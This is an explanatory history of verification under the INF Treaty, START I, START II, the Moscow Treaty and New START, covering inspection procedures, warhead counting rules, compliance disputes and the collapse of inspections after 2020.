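Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. Neither side could build or flight-test them, or keep their launchers. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal. The two sides had three years to destroy their stocks, and both met the deadline. The totals below come from the National Security Archive.

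| Missiles destroyed by May 1991 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000–5,500 km) | 677 | 889 |
| Shorter range (500–1,000 km) | 169 | 957 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The Soviet missiles included 239 new SS-23s, which Soviet officials said could fly only 400 km and so fell outside the ban. Soviet officers criticised Gorbachev heavily for including them in the treaty.

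The treaty did not require either side to destroy its warheads, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that each could rework them for weapons the treaty did not cover. Soviet long-range missiles could still hit every city the SS-20s had threatened. The main military gain was that both sides got rid of weapons that would have given leaders only minutes to decide whether an attack was real.

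### Lists, visits and witnessed destruction

The United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers, the sites that held them, and the dimensions of each type, and they updated the figures every six months. Inspectors then checked the lists in person through baseline inspections, which gave both sides a confirmed starting count. For 60 days from 1 July 1988, American teams could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and Soviet teams could visit 31 sites in the United States and five Western European countries.

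The inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, balanced the need for surprise against the host's need to protect its secrets. A team of up to ten inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The host had nine hours to get the team there, and during that time it could not remove banned items from the site. On arrival, the escorts told the team how many missiles and launchers were present. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item, but not anything smaller. If they wanted a photograph, an escort had to take it with the team's instant camera, and each side kept a print.

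Teams of up to 20 inspectors attended the eliminations, where they checked the missiles against the host's notification and then watched crews burn, blow up, crush or launch them. Soviet crews destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s at Kapustin Yar in May 1991. After a base disposed of its missiles, inspectors made a close-out visit to confirm that the banned activity had stopped.

A country might have brought hidden missiles back to an empty base, so each side could also make short-notice visits to listed sites, including closed ones. The treaty allowed each side 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side used all 60 of its visits in the first three years.

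Some former SS-20 bases now housed the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile with one warhead. A sealed canister on a truck, declared to hold an SS-25, could have held an SS-20 instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20's three warheads give off a different pattern from the SS-25's one. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured known examples of both missiles. At later inspections, Americans took readings outside each canister and compared them with the earlier ones. If a reading differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviet crew had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the crew to open, whatever the readings.

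Planners expected the American share of the inspection work to take up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. According to a 1990s count reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, American teams had made 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams, excluding the permanent monitoring at the factory gates. A joint Special Verification Commission settled the details. It met 26 times in 13 years, according to the U.S. Department of State, and amended the inspection procedures 16 times.

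### At the factory gate

The hardest case was Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow. Its missile plant had assembled the SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and watched the gate day and night. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 m long on the SS-20 and 3.07 m long on the SS-25. Inspectors could use that difference as follows:

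1. Before a shipment reached the gate, Soviet officials had to declare it if it was large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 or its longest stage. They also had to state whether it contained a missile.
2. The Americans weighed and measured the railcar. If it was too small or too light to carry an SS-20, they let it go.
3. If a large enough railcar supposedly carried something else, the Soviet side had to prove it, for example by showing the Americans the inside.
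4. If the railcar carried a declared missile, the Americans could X-ray the canister with a machine called CargoScan and read off the length and diameter of the missile inside. A second stage of 3.07 m fitted an SS-25, while 2.87 m would have exposed an SS-20.
5. Eight times a year, the Americans could choose a canister for the Soviet side to open, and measure the missile where it lay.

The verdict therefore depended on 20 cm. The Americans did not need to know what fuel the missile burned or how its guidance worked.

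The eight openings would have been a fairly weak check on their own. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and five of them were disguised SS-20s. The chance that eight random openings would miss all five is (72/80) × (71/79) × (70/78) × (69/77) × (68/76), or about 58 per cent. The remaining 42 per cent risk of exposure might still have deterred Soviet leaders, since finding a single SS-20 would have proved the violation. X-raying every missile would have made exposure much more likely, but the Americans had no working scanner for the first 20 months.

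The introduction of the X-ray scanner caused the worst dispute at Votkinsk. Early in 1990 Soviet officials objected to the X-ray safety rules and to how the Americans stored the scanner's tapes. On 1 March they refused to send a loaded railcar through the machine. The car sat under American watch in a building at the gate until 9 March, when the Soviet side removed it and sent out two more without scans. The American commander invoked his right to see inside the first canister, and the Soviet side opened it. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and changed the procedures enough to satisfy the Soviet side without making the scanner less useful. It was running by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

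Soviet inspectors kept the same watch at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made Pershing II rocket motors until 1987. The United States had offered the plant mainly to make the arrangement reciprocal, and the inspectors had little to find there.

### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The treaty survived the break-up of the Soviet Union. Six of the successor states had sites open to inspection, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took an active part, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years and expired at the end of May 2001. Each government then had to rely mostly on its own intelligence to detect INF violations, although American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I, which covered long-range missiles.

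In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. In 2017 American officials said that Russia had begun to deploy the missile, which they identified as the 9M729. The treaty let a country test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from the ground, at any range, if it used a fixed test launcher. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said that Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test might have looked legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly a banned distance.

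Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign military attachés a 9M729 canister and launcher, and said that the missile could fly 480 km at most. American officials stayed away, saying that inspecting a parked missile would not reveal its range. Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty. It said that American missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland used a launcher that could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that the treaty banned American armed drones and some target missiles. The United States replied that the launchers in Europe lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks and that the treaty did not cover the drones or the targets. It never published the flight data behind its own charge, so outsiders could not check the evidence, but the other NATO governments endorsed the charge in December 2018.

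*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the INF Treaty's verification or in the similar systems that followed, and concludes that they caught every known attempt at a serious violation. A violation that went undetected would not appear in that record. American intelligence caught the 9M729 missile, since INF inspections had ended 13 years before the public accusation. Continued inspections might not have helped much, because inspectors could measure a missile's size but not its range, which was in dispute, and they had no right to visit undeclared sites.

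After detecting the 9M729 missile, the United States spent years trying to persuade Russia to give it up. American officials raised the issue repeatedly in private, called the Special Verification Commission back into session in 2016 after a gap of more than a decade, imposed sanctions on Russian firms and began research on a missile of their own, but Russia kept the 9M729. Gorbachev had given up the Krasnoyarsk radar partly to get a new treaty, but Putin had no comparable reason to give up the missile. He had complained since 2007 that the treaty bound Russia while its neighbours were free to build such missiles. The threat of American withdrawal was also a weak deterrent, because withdrawal would free Russia to deploy the missile openly. Some American officials wanted to leave the treaty anyway because China, which had never joined, had built hundreds of missiles in the banned range.

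The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia did the same with its own obligations in response, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 km, using the same family of launcher that Russia had complained about in Romania. Russia offered a moratorium on deploying such missiles, but NATO rejected it because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it announced it no longer felt bound by its moratorium.

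## START I and the counting of strategic arsenals

SALT I had limited launchers but left each side free to put more warheads on them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, limited warheads as well. Reagan proposed it in May 1982, and talks opened in Geneva that June. The Soviet Union broke them off in November 1983, when American intermediate-range missiles began to arrive in Europe, and returned in 1985. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Moscow on 31 July 1991.

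Satellites could not see warheads, so counting them directly would have required foreign inspectors in every silo, submarine and bunker. The negotiators instead limited missiles and bombers and agreed on how many warheads to attribute to each type. The sum of the warheads attributed to a side's missiles and bombers counted toward the treaty's ceiling of 6,000, as the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* explains. Arms controllers call this convention a counting rule and the resulting sum the accountable total.

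### The ceilings

The final limits, from the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, applied to each side from seven years after the treaty took effect.

| What the treaty limited | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Heavy ICBMs (part of the 1,600) | 154 |
| Warheads attributed to all deployed missiles and bombers | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ICBMs and submarine missiles (part of the 6,000) | 4,900 |
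| Warheads on heavy ICBMs (part of the 4,900) | 1,540 |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs (part of the 4,900) | 1,100 |
| Total throw-weight of deployed missiles | 3,600 tonnes |

The sub-limits mainly restricted Soviet weapons. The only heavy ICBM was the ten-warhead SS-18, and the Soviet Union had to give up half of its 308. Only the Soviet Union had deployed mobile ICBMs, which American satellites had trouble finding. The treaty also capped throw-weight, the weight of everything on the front end of a missile, including its warheads and guidance system, because a missile with throw-weight to spare could carry more warheads later.

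Both sides also had to meet interim ceilings of 9,150 warheads after three years and 7,950 after five, so neither had to disarm far ahead of the other. The trouble with both 1946 plans had been that they required one side to do so.

### How missiles and bombers became warheads

Every missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number of warheads listed for that type in the treaty's database, regardless of how many it carried. A launcher counted as holding a missile even when it was empty. A new silo began to count once builders had dug it and poured its concrete, or a year after they started digging, whichever came first.

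New missiles needed a different rule, because a country might declare a low number and add warheads later. The treaty assigned each new type as many warheads as the largest number of re-entry vehicles it had carried in any test flight. (A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere.) Simulated releases of re-entry vehicles counted too. Most new types also had a minimum, which was 40 per cent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on the missile, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kg and re-entry vehicles of 150 kg gives 800 ÷ 150 = 5.3, so it would have counted as at least five warheads even if its owner had tested it with only one.

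A side could also lower the number of warheads attributed to a few existing missile types, by up to 1,250 warheads in all. For the American Minuteman III, and for any other missile that lost more than two warheads, the side had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. Putting the warheads back would therefore take longer.

START I undercounted the weapons on bombers. An American bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty let it carry 20. A Soviet one counted as eight and could carry 16. These lower counts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and any beyond that counted at their full load. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it had on board. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poor weapons for a surprise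 attack, so undercounting them favoured the part of each arsenal that did least harm to strategic stability. It also suited the United States, which had more bombers.

The following table applies the American rules to an invented force. In the last column, the country puts half the permitted warheads on its multiple-warhead missiles and keeps only a few weapons ready for each bomber.

| Weapon | Number | Counted for each | Accountable total | Real total, full load | Real total, light load |
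|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM with one warhead | 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| ICBM with up to ten warheads | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Submarine missile with up to eight warheads | 300 | 8 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Bomber with up to 20 cruise missiles | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Bomber with up to 16 bombs | 50 | 1 | 50 | 800 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | | 4,750 | 6,500 | 2,600 |

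The accountable total is 4,750 in either case. With a full load, the country has 6,500 real weapons, which is legal even though it exceeds the ceiling of 6,000. The difference between the real and accountable totals comes entirely from the bombers, which count as 1,050 warheads but carry 2,800. With a light load, the country has 2,600 real weapons, little more than half the accountable total.

In practice, START's counting rules produced both undercounts and overcounts. The U.S. Department of State's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) lists 94 American bombers with cruise missiles in January 2009. These bombers counted as 940 warheads but could have carried 1,880. The overcount was much larger, because by then the United States had taken many warheads off its missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the American total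 under START rules in July 2009 was over 5,900, while the Pentagon put deployed warheads below 2,200.

Russia's actual force was also smaller than its accountable one. In January 2009, Russia had 3,909 warheads on 814 delivery vehicles under the treaty's counting rules. Figures in *Last START data exchange* (2009) imply that it actually had about 634 delivery vehicles at the time, able to carry some 2,825 warheads. Much of the gap probably came from old launchers, which counted until Russia eliminated them under the treaty's procedures.

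START I prohibited deploying a missile with more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. For missiles, at least, the accountable total was therefore an upper bound on the real one, which gave a worried rival most of what it needed to know.

### Looking for hidden missiles

Satellites and other national technical means still supplied most of the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The treaty's other measures made that information easier to interpret and filled some of its gaps.

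American planners worried most about extra mobile ICBMs. A truck-mounted missile can be hidden in a forest or a shed, and nobody in Washington knew exactly how many the Soviet Union had built. The first check was the data exchange, updated every six months as under the INF Treaty. Detecting a false declaration still required inspections, but the exchange gave inspectors a list to check, and a missile found at any unlisted location was evidence of a violation.

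Notifications covered the time between updates. A side had to give 24 hours' notice before moving a mobile ICBM from one base to another, and confirm its arrival within 48 hours. The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanent link between the two governments, and the receiving side had to acknowledge them within an hour. If satellite images showed a missile convoy that the other side had not reported, analysts knew at once that something was wrong.

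Lists and messages could not show what was inside a garage, so START I required road-mobile launchers to be based in fenced-off zones of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. Up to seven times a year, each side could request an open display. Within 12 hours of the request, the host had to open the garage roofs in the chosen zones and move the launchers at least halfway out. It had to leave them there until 18 hours after the request so that satellites could count them. The requesting side could also choose an air base and have the bombers there lined up outdoors.

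Satellites could count launchers, but they could not tell a declared missile from a hidden one that had replaced it. The treaty database therefore listed a serial number for each mobile ICBM, and inspectors could read the number on site. American monitors at the gate of the Votkinsk factory also counted new missiles as they left. After a field exercise, inspectors could visit the base and check again, in case hidden missiles had come back with the declared ones.

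The Congressional Research Service concludes that START I's verification measures would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some extra missiles, though bringing them near the deployed force would have been risky. The treaty also limited each side to 250 mobile missiles in storage, which restricted how quickly either could exceed the treaty's limits on deployed forces using declared missiles.

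### Looking for hidden warheads

A missile carrying too many warheads looks the same from outside as a legal one, so START I let inspectors visit bases at short notice ten times a year and choose a missile for a re-entry vehicle inspection. The host opened the missile's front end but could keep it covered, as long as the inspectors could see that it held no more warheads than the treaty attributed to that type. The inspectors learned nothing about the warheads' design and did not always learn their actual number, since a missile listed with eight might carry five.

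Inspecting only ten missiles a year could miss a small violation but would expose a large one. Suppose a country secretly put two extra warheads on 50 of its 500 missiles. The chance that ten random picks would miss all 50 is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, but the country would have gained only 100 warheads, which hardly matter beside 6,000. To gain 1,000, it would have to put two extra warheads on all 500 missiles, and the first inspection would expose it. This assumes that the crew could not remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrived, which is why the notice was short.

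Test flights give earlier warning than inspections of deployed missiles. During a test, a missile broadcasts technical measurements called telemetry, from which the other side can work out its throw-weight and the number of times it manoeuvred to release a re-entry vehicle. SALT II only partially banned encoding telemetry and left the testing country to judge what it could encode. START I banned encryption, jamming and narrow-beam transmission on all but a small number of flights each year. It also required each side to hand over tapes of the broadcasts afterwards. A country that wanted to put 12 warheads on a missile listed with ten would have had to test it where the other side could observe, or rely on an untested weapon.

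### Destroying old weapons

Without rules for disposal, a side could have declared a weapon retired and kept it in working order. START I counted launchers and bombers until their owner had destroyed or converted them by agreed steps, which the other side could confirm by satellite or inspection. The US Air Force cut up old B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert by dropping a six-tonne steel blade on them, then left the pieces in the open for three months so that Russian satellites could see them. Owners had to eliminate mobile missiles at listed sites. They could choose how to eliminate silo and submarine missiles, presumably because these missiles were of little use without a launcher.

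The Federation of American Scientists' *20th Anniversary of START* (2011) notes that START I did not require either side to destroy any warheads. Each side could take them off its missiles and put them in storage.

### The inspections

The table groups the inspections that the Congressional Research Service describes.

| Inspection | How often | What inspectors were looking for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Once at each declared site, in the first months | Errors in the first declaration |
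| New facility | Within 60 days of notice | Undeclared items at a new site |
| Data update and suspect site | 15 a year between them | Errors in later declarations; secret assembly of mobile ICBMs |
| Re-entry vehicle | 10 a year | Extra warheads on a missile |
| Formerly declared facility | 3 a year | Weapons brought back to a closed site |
| Post-exercise | After exercises with mobile ICBMs | Extra missiles among those returning |
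| Conversion or elimination | As needed | Weapons that still worked |
| Close-out | Within 60 days of notice | Facilities not really shut down |
| Exhibition | In the first months, and for new types | Missiles and bombers that did not match their description |

"Suspect-site" inspections covered only a small number of places already listed in the treaty's database, so inspectors had no right to visit a plant that the other side had never declared. Either government could also suspend inspections, displays and most notifications by announcing an "operational dispersal", in which it spread out its forces to protect them in a crisis. The treaty set no limit on how long this could last. Monitoring might therefore have stopped just when each side most wanted to know what the other was doing, although a sudden announcement would itself have been a warning.

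The two sides carried out more than 1,100 inspections in 15 years, according to *Implementation of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection and Escort Provisions* (Myers, 2010), Senate testimony by the head of the Pentagon agency responsible for the American teams. By the end, the visits had become routine. *Russians make history as START draws to end* (Knee, 2009) describes one of the last, in September 2009, when Russian inspectors checked re-entry vehicles at a missile base in Wyoming. Participants told the Congressional Research Service that they had learned useful things, unrelated to the treaty's limits, about the other side's weapons and procedures, and that regular contact eased suspicion.

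Disputes went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which met whenever either side asked. Like the SALT commission, it could not impose penalties. It also adjusted the rules as problems came up. It adopted at least 45 numbered agreements, including one that changed the limit on missile launchers at space-launch sites.

Public sources describe few of the disputes. The best-known arose in 1994, when the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that Russia had turned an SS-19 missile into a space rocket without the required notice. Russia argued that some of the reporting rules did not apply to missiles rebuilt this way. The United States feared losing count of Russian ICBMs, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead. The two sides settled the matter in 1995. The State Department reported in July 2010 that Russia still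 had compliance problems when the treaty expired, but did not identify them publicly. Nothing in the public record suggests that Russia ever exceeded the main limits.

### Four successors to one signatory

The Soviet Union dissolved within five months of signing START I, leaving its long-range weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. If Russia alone had taken over the treaty, the other three might have become nuclear powers with no treaty limits on their arsenals and no inspectors.

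In May 1992 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a protocol in Lisbon that made them all parties to START I. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also undertook to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. START I took effect on 5 December 1994, more than three years after Bush and Gorbachev had signed it. The U.S. Department of State's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1* lists all five states as parties. American teams inspected sites in all four former Soviet republics. Each of the four also sent inspectors to the United States, though Russia carried out most of these inspections.

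The new states also had to pay for cutting up submarines and blowing up silos while their economies were collapsing. The United States paid for much of it through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, known as Nunn–Lugar after the two senators who created it. By 2010, according to Myers, the programme had dismantled missiles, submarines and bombers that could have carried more than 7,500 warheads, and had improved security at Russian warhead stores. Myers's agency ran the programme, so he had reason to present it well, but the treaty's own data support his main point, showing that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had no deployed long-range weapons left by January 2009.

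The United States was thus paying to destroy weapons built to attack it. START I set the deadlines and procedures, Nunn–Lugar supplied the money, and inspectors could confirm the result. The former Soviet states probably could not have met the final limits on time by themselves. Both sides met them in December 2001. START I does not account for all of the reductions, because the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed much of the reason for keeping such large forces, and both governments had already made unilateral cuts in 1991.

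### START II and the Moscow Treaty

Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II in January 1993, before START I had taken effect. It would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles and cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads. *START II* (1993) gave the two sides until January 2003 to finish. The first of two stages would have cut warheads on heavy ICBMs to 650, compared with 1,540 under START I, and the second would have eliminated them.

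START II never took effect. The US Senate approved it in 1996, but the Russian parliament did not do so until 2000, and then on the condition that the ABM Treaty remain in force. The two governments agreed in 1997 to move the deadline for the first stage of reductions to the end of 2004, but the Senate never approved the change. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia dropped START II.

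By then Bush's son, President George W. Bush, had signed a much simpler agreement with Putin. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of May 2002, known as SORT or the Moscow Treaty, required each side to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012. It had no counting rules, interim limits or verification measures. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, told the Senate that it needed none, because it only recorded cuts that both sides had already announced and had no reason to evade. Bush's officials added that START I's inspections would continue.

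START I's inspections could not show whether either side met SORT's limit. In January 2009 the United States had 336 launchers for Trident II submarine missiles. Each missile counted as eight warheads under START I, for a total of 2,688. If the missiles carried four each, the total was 1,344. A Russian inspector could confirm that a missile held no more than eight warheads, but had no right to learn whether it held four or seven. SORT did not define a deployed warhead, so each side declared the number it wished to count, and the other could not check it. The limit applied on only one day, so neither side could violate it before then.

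Rumsfeld turned out to be right about incentives, at least on the American side. Kristensen reported in *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* that the United States reached 2,200 warheads in 2009, three and a half years early. A limit that both sides want to meet anyway hardly needs inspectors, but it also does little to restrain either side. The Congressional Research Service notes that verification had also given each government a detailed picture of the other's forces, and that SORT on its own would have provided none of that information.

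START I expired on 5 December 2009, before the United States and Russia had finished negotiating its successor. The last American inspectors had to leave Russia by midnight the night before. For the next 14 months, SORT was the only treaty limiting the two countries' long-range warheads, and neither country could inspect the other's bases. New START replaced SORT in February 2011. SORT's limit would have applied on only one day, nearly two years later.

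## New START and the end of its inspections and limits

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, four months after START I had expired. The US Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26. Opponents complained that it left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, and some feared that it would hamper American missile defence. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five more.

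Each side had until February 2018 to get down to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. Both met the deadline. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a US government commentary written for the Senate, explains that negotiators added the ceiling of 800 to guard against breakout. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos and loaded them quickly in a crisis. A missile removed from its silo for maintenance no longer counted toward the 700, but the silo still counted toward the 800. The country had to report the change within five days.

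### Counting real warheads

START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile, so a missile built for eight warheads but carrying four counted as four. Re-entry vehicles with conventional warheads counted too. Decoys and ballast did not, but the owner had to be able to show inspectors that they were not nuclear.

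Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so a literal count would have been zero, even though the weapons were stored on or near the air bases. The negotiators justified the low figure of one with the same argument used in START I, that bombers are too slow for a first strike.

The invented force that counted as 4,750 warheads under START I would have had a much more realistic total of 2,150 under New START if its multiple-warhead missiles were loaded to half capacity. That total consists of 300 + 500 + 1,200 warheads on missiles, plus 150 for its bombers. If the country had enough warheads in storage, it could fill its missiles and reach 3,850, which specialists call uploading. New START prohibited uploading beyond the ceiling, but it did not require either side to destroy the warheads it took off its missiles.

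The new rules also stopped counting some warheads that existed only on paper. The US Navy had converted four ballistic missile submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, but START I still counted eight warheads for each of the 24 old missile tubes on each submarine, or 768 in total. Under New START, the old tubes no longer counted once the Americans showed Russian inspectors that the tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles.

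### Cheaper and lighter checks

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead ceiling | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Separate limits on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 warheads; 250 missiles in storage | None |
| Unique identifiers (serial numbers) in the shared database | Mobile ICBMs | All missiles and heavy bombers |
| Monitoring at missile factories | Inspectors at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile leaves |
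| Test-flight data | Tapes of most flights | Data from an agreed number of flights a year |
| Inspections | 28 a year under three quotas, and others as needed | 18 a year |

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) explains why the United States was willing to give up its inspectors at the Votkinsk factory gate and its special limits on mobile missiles. Soviet factories had produced dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, while Russia was adding fewer than ten. American monitors had spent 15 years counting mobile missiles as they entered and left the force, so Washington was fairly sure how many there were. Russia objected that the old restrictions applied only to its forces. American officials accepted that mobile missiles improved strategic stability because an enemy could not easily destroy them in a first strike.

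The wider use of unique identifiers made up for part of the loss. The database now listed the identifier and location of every missile, not just the mobile ones, and the owner had to update it whenever a missile moved between sites.

Disposal became cheaper as well. The US Air Force could fill 100 empty silos with gravel instead of blowing them up, and the Navy could disable a launch tube by removing its hatch and other parts without cutting up the submarine. The Navy planned to disable four of the 24 tubes on each submarine this way. But a tube that stays in the hull is easier to bring back into service than one that has been scrapped.

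The treaty also had at least one possible gap. It defined a mobile launcher as self-propelled, which describes a truck but not a railcar, and some critics worried that Russia could put missiles on trains without counting them toward the limits. The Congressional Research Service thought the treaty's broader definition of an ICBM launcher would cover rail launchers. The two governments could have settled the details in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled disputes under New START as earlier commissions had under SALT I and START I.

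### From notice to count

Each side could make ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight "Type Two" inspections at places such as storage sites, repair plants and test ranges. A Type One inspection at a missile base included a count of the warheads on one missile. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes the procedure in detail from start to finish.

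If American inspectors want to visit a Russian silo base and give the minimum 32 hours' notice at noon on a Monday, a team of up to ten can land at 8 p.m. on Tuesday. The Russians do not yet know which base the team will visit, and its leader has four hours to name one.

If the leader names the base at midnight, the Russians have until 1 a.m. on Wednesday to freeze activity there. After that they may not open silo doors, start work on any missile's re-entry vehicles, or let anything large enough to hold a missile leave. They have 24 hours from midnight to bring the team to the base. They must also state how many missiles are there. If fewer than half of the missiles based at the site are present, the team can choose another base or go home without using up one of its ten visits.

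On arrival, the team receives a written list of the number of warheads on each deployed missile at the base. The leader then chooses one missile to inspect and one silo that the Russians have declared empty. This order matters because the Russians must commit to a warhead count for every missile before they know which one they will have to open.

If the leader chooses a missile listed with three warheads, the inspectors use a satellite receiver to confirm they are at the right silo, then watch the door open, normally from within 50 metres. A Russian crew removes the missile's front section, which holds the warheads. The inspectors check that vehicles and containers entering the area hold no re-entry vehicles. Some inspectors may look into the silo for up to three minutes each to confirm that the whole front section has come off. The inspectors follow the front section to a building they have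 already searched, and watch or seal the exits while the crew, out of their sight, covers each re-entry vehicle.

Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from no more than five metres away. If there are three, the declaration was correct. If there is a fourth object that the Russians call a decoy, they have to show that it isn't nuclear, which they may do by placing a neutron detector beside it. If the average reading is no higher than a threshold based on the natural background, both sides record the object as non-nuclear. The inspectors can then look around the building again, in case the crew took a warhead off while covering the others.

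START I inspectors could confirm only that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to its type, while New START inspectors could check the exact number. The odds of catching a cheat in a single year were still the same. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads, ten checks of randomly chosen missiles would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing them all. Over three years, that chance would fall to about 4 per cent (0.9³⁰).

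*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law, reports that the two sides had made 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by 1 February 2023. All the inspections took place in roughly the first nine years, an average of about 36 a year, which was the full quota for both sides combined. Notifications averaged almost six a day over the whole period.

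### How the inspections ended

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, President Joe Biden and Putin agreed to extend it for five years. The treaty allowed no further extensions.

By the time the United States tried to restart inspections, Russia had invaded Ukraine. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause in inspections, and on 8 August it gave notice of one. Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection. According to the American commentary, the clause it used was meant for rare exceptions, such as when a natural disaster had damaged a base. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, Russia complained that closed airspace and visa problems were keeping its own inspectors out of the United States.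 The State Department (2023) replied that the United States had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022, and that Russia had not announced an inspection since 25 February 2020.

In November 2022 Russia called off a session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission four days before it was due to open. It blamed the state of relations with Washington and refused to set a new date. The two governments had lost both their inspections and their regular forum for settling disputes. In January 2023 the State Department formally found that Russia was not complying with its obligations to allow inspections and to meet in the commission.

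Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, though not withdrawing. The Russian foreign ministry argued that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and that this had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Russia had signed. It promised Russia would still observe the numerical limits until the treaty expired and would keep giving notice of missile launches. The United States said the suspension had no legal effect and that Russia remained bound by the whole treaty.

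The United States responded by withholding information. In March it refused to give Russia its half-yearly data, though it published its totals in May. In June it stopped sending Russia day-to-day notifications and missile-test data. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said this would keep Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to obey. Washington described the measures as reversible and hoped they would bring Russia back into compliance. Russia did not comply, probably because Putin had already decided he could do without American data.

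### Whether Russia kept the warhead limit

In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers. The United States had 1,419 on 662 in March 2023. Russia was well below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers but only one warhead below the 1,550-warhead limit, so it would have exceeded that limit by adding two warheads to a single missile.

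The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), by American, Russian and German experts, judged that each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well with its own satellites and sensors, but that without inspections and notifications, each would gradually lose confidence in its estimate of the other's warheads.

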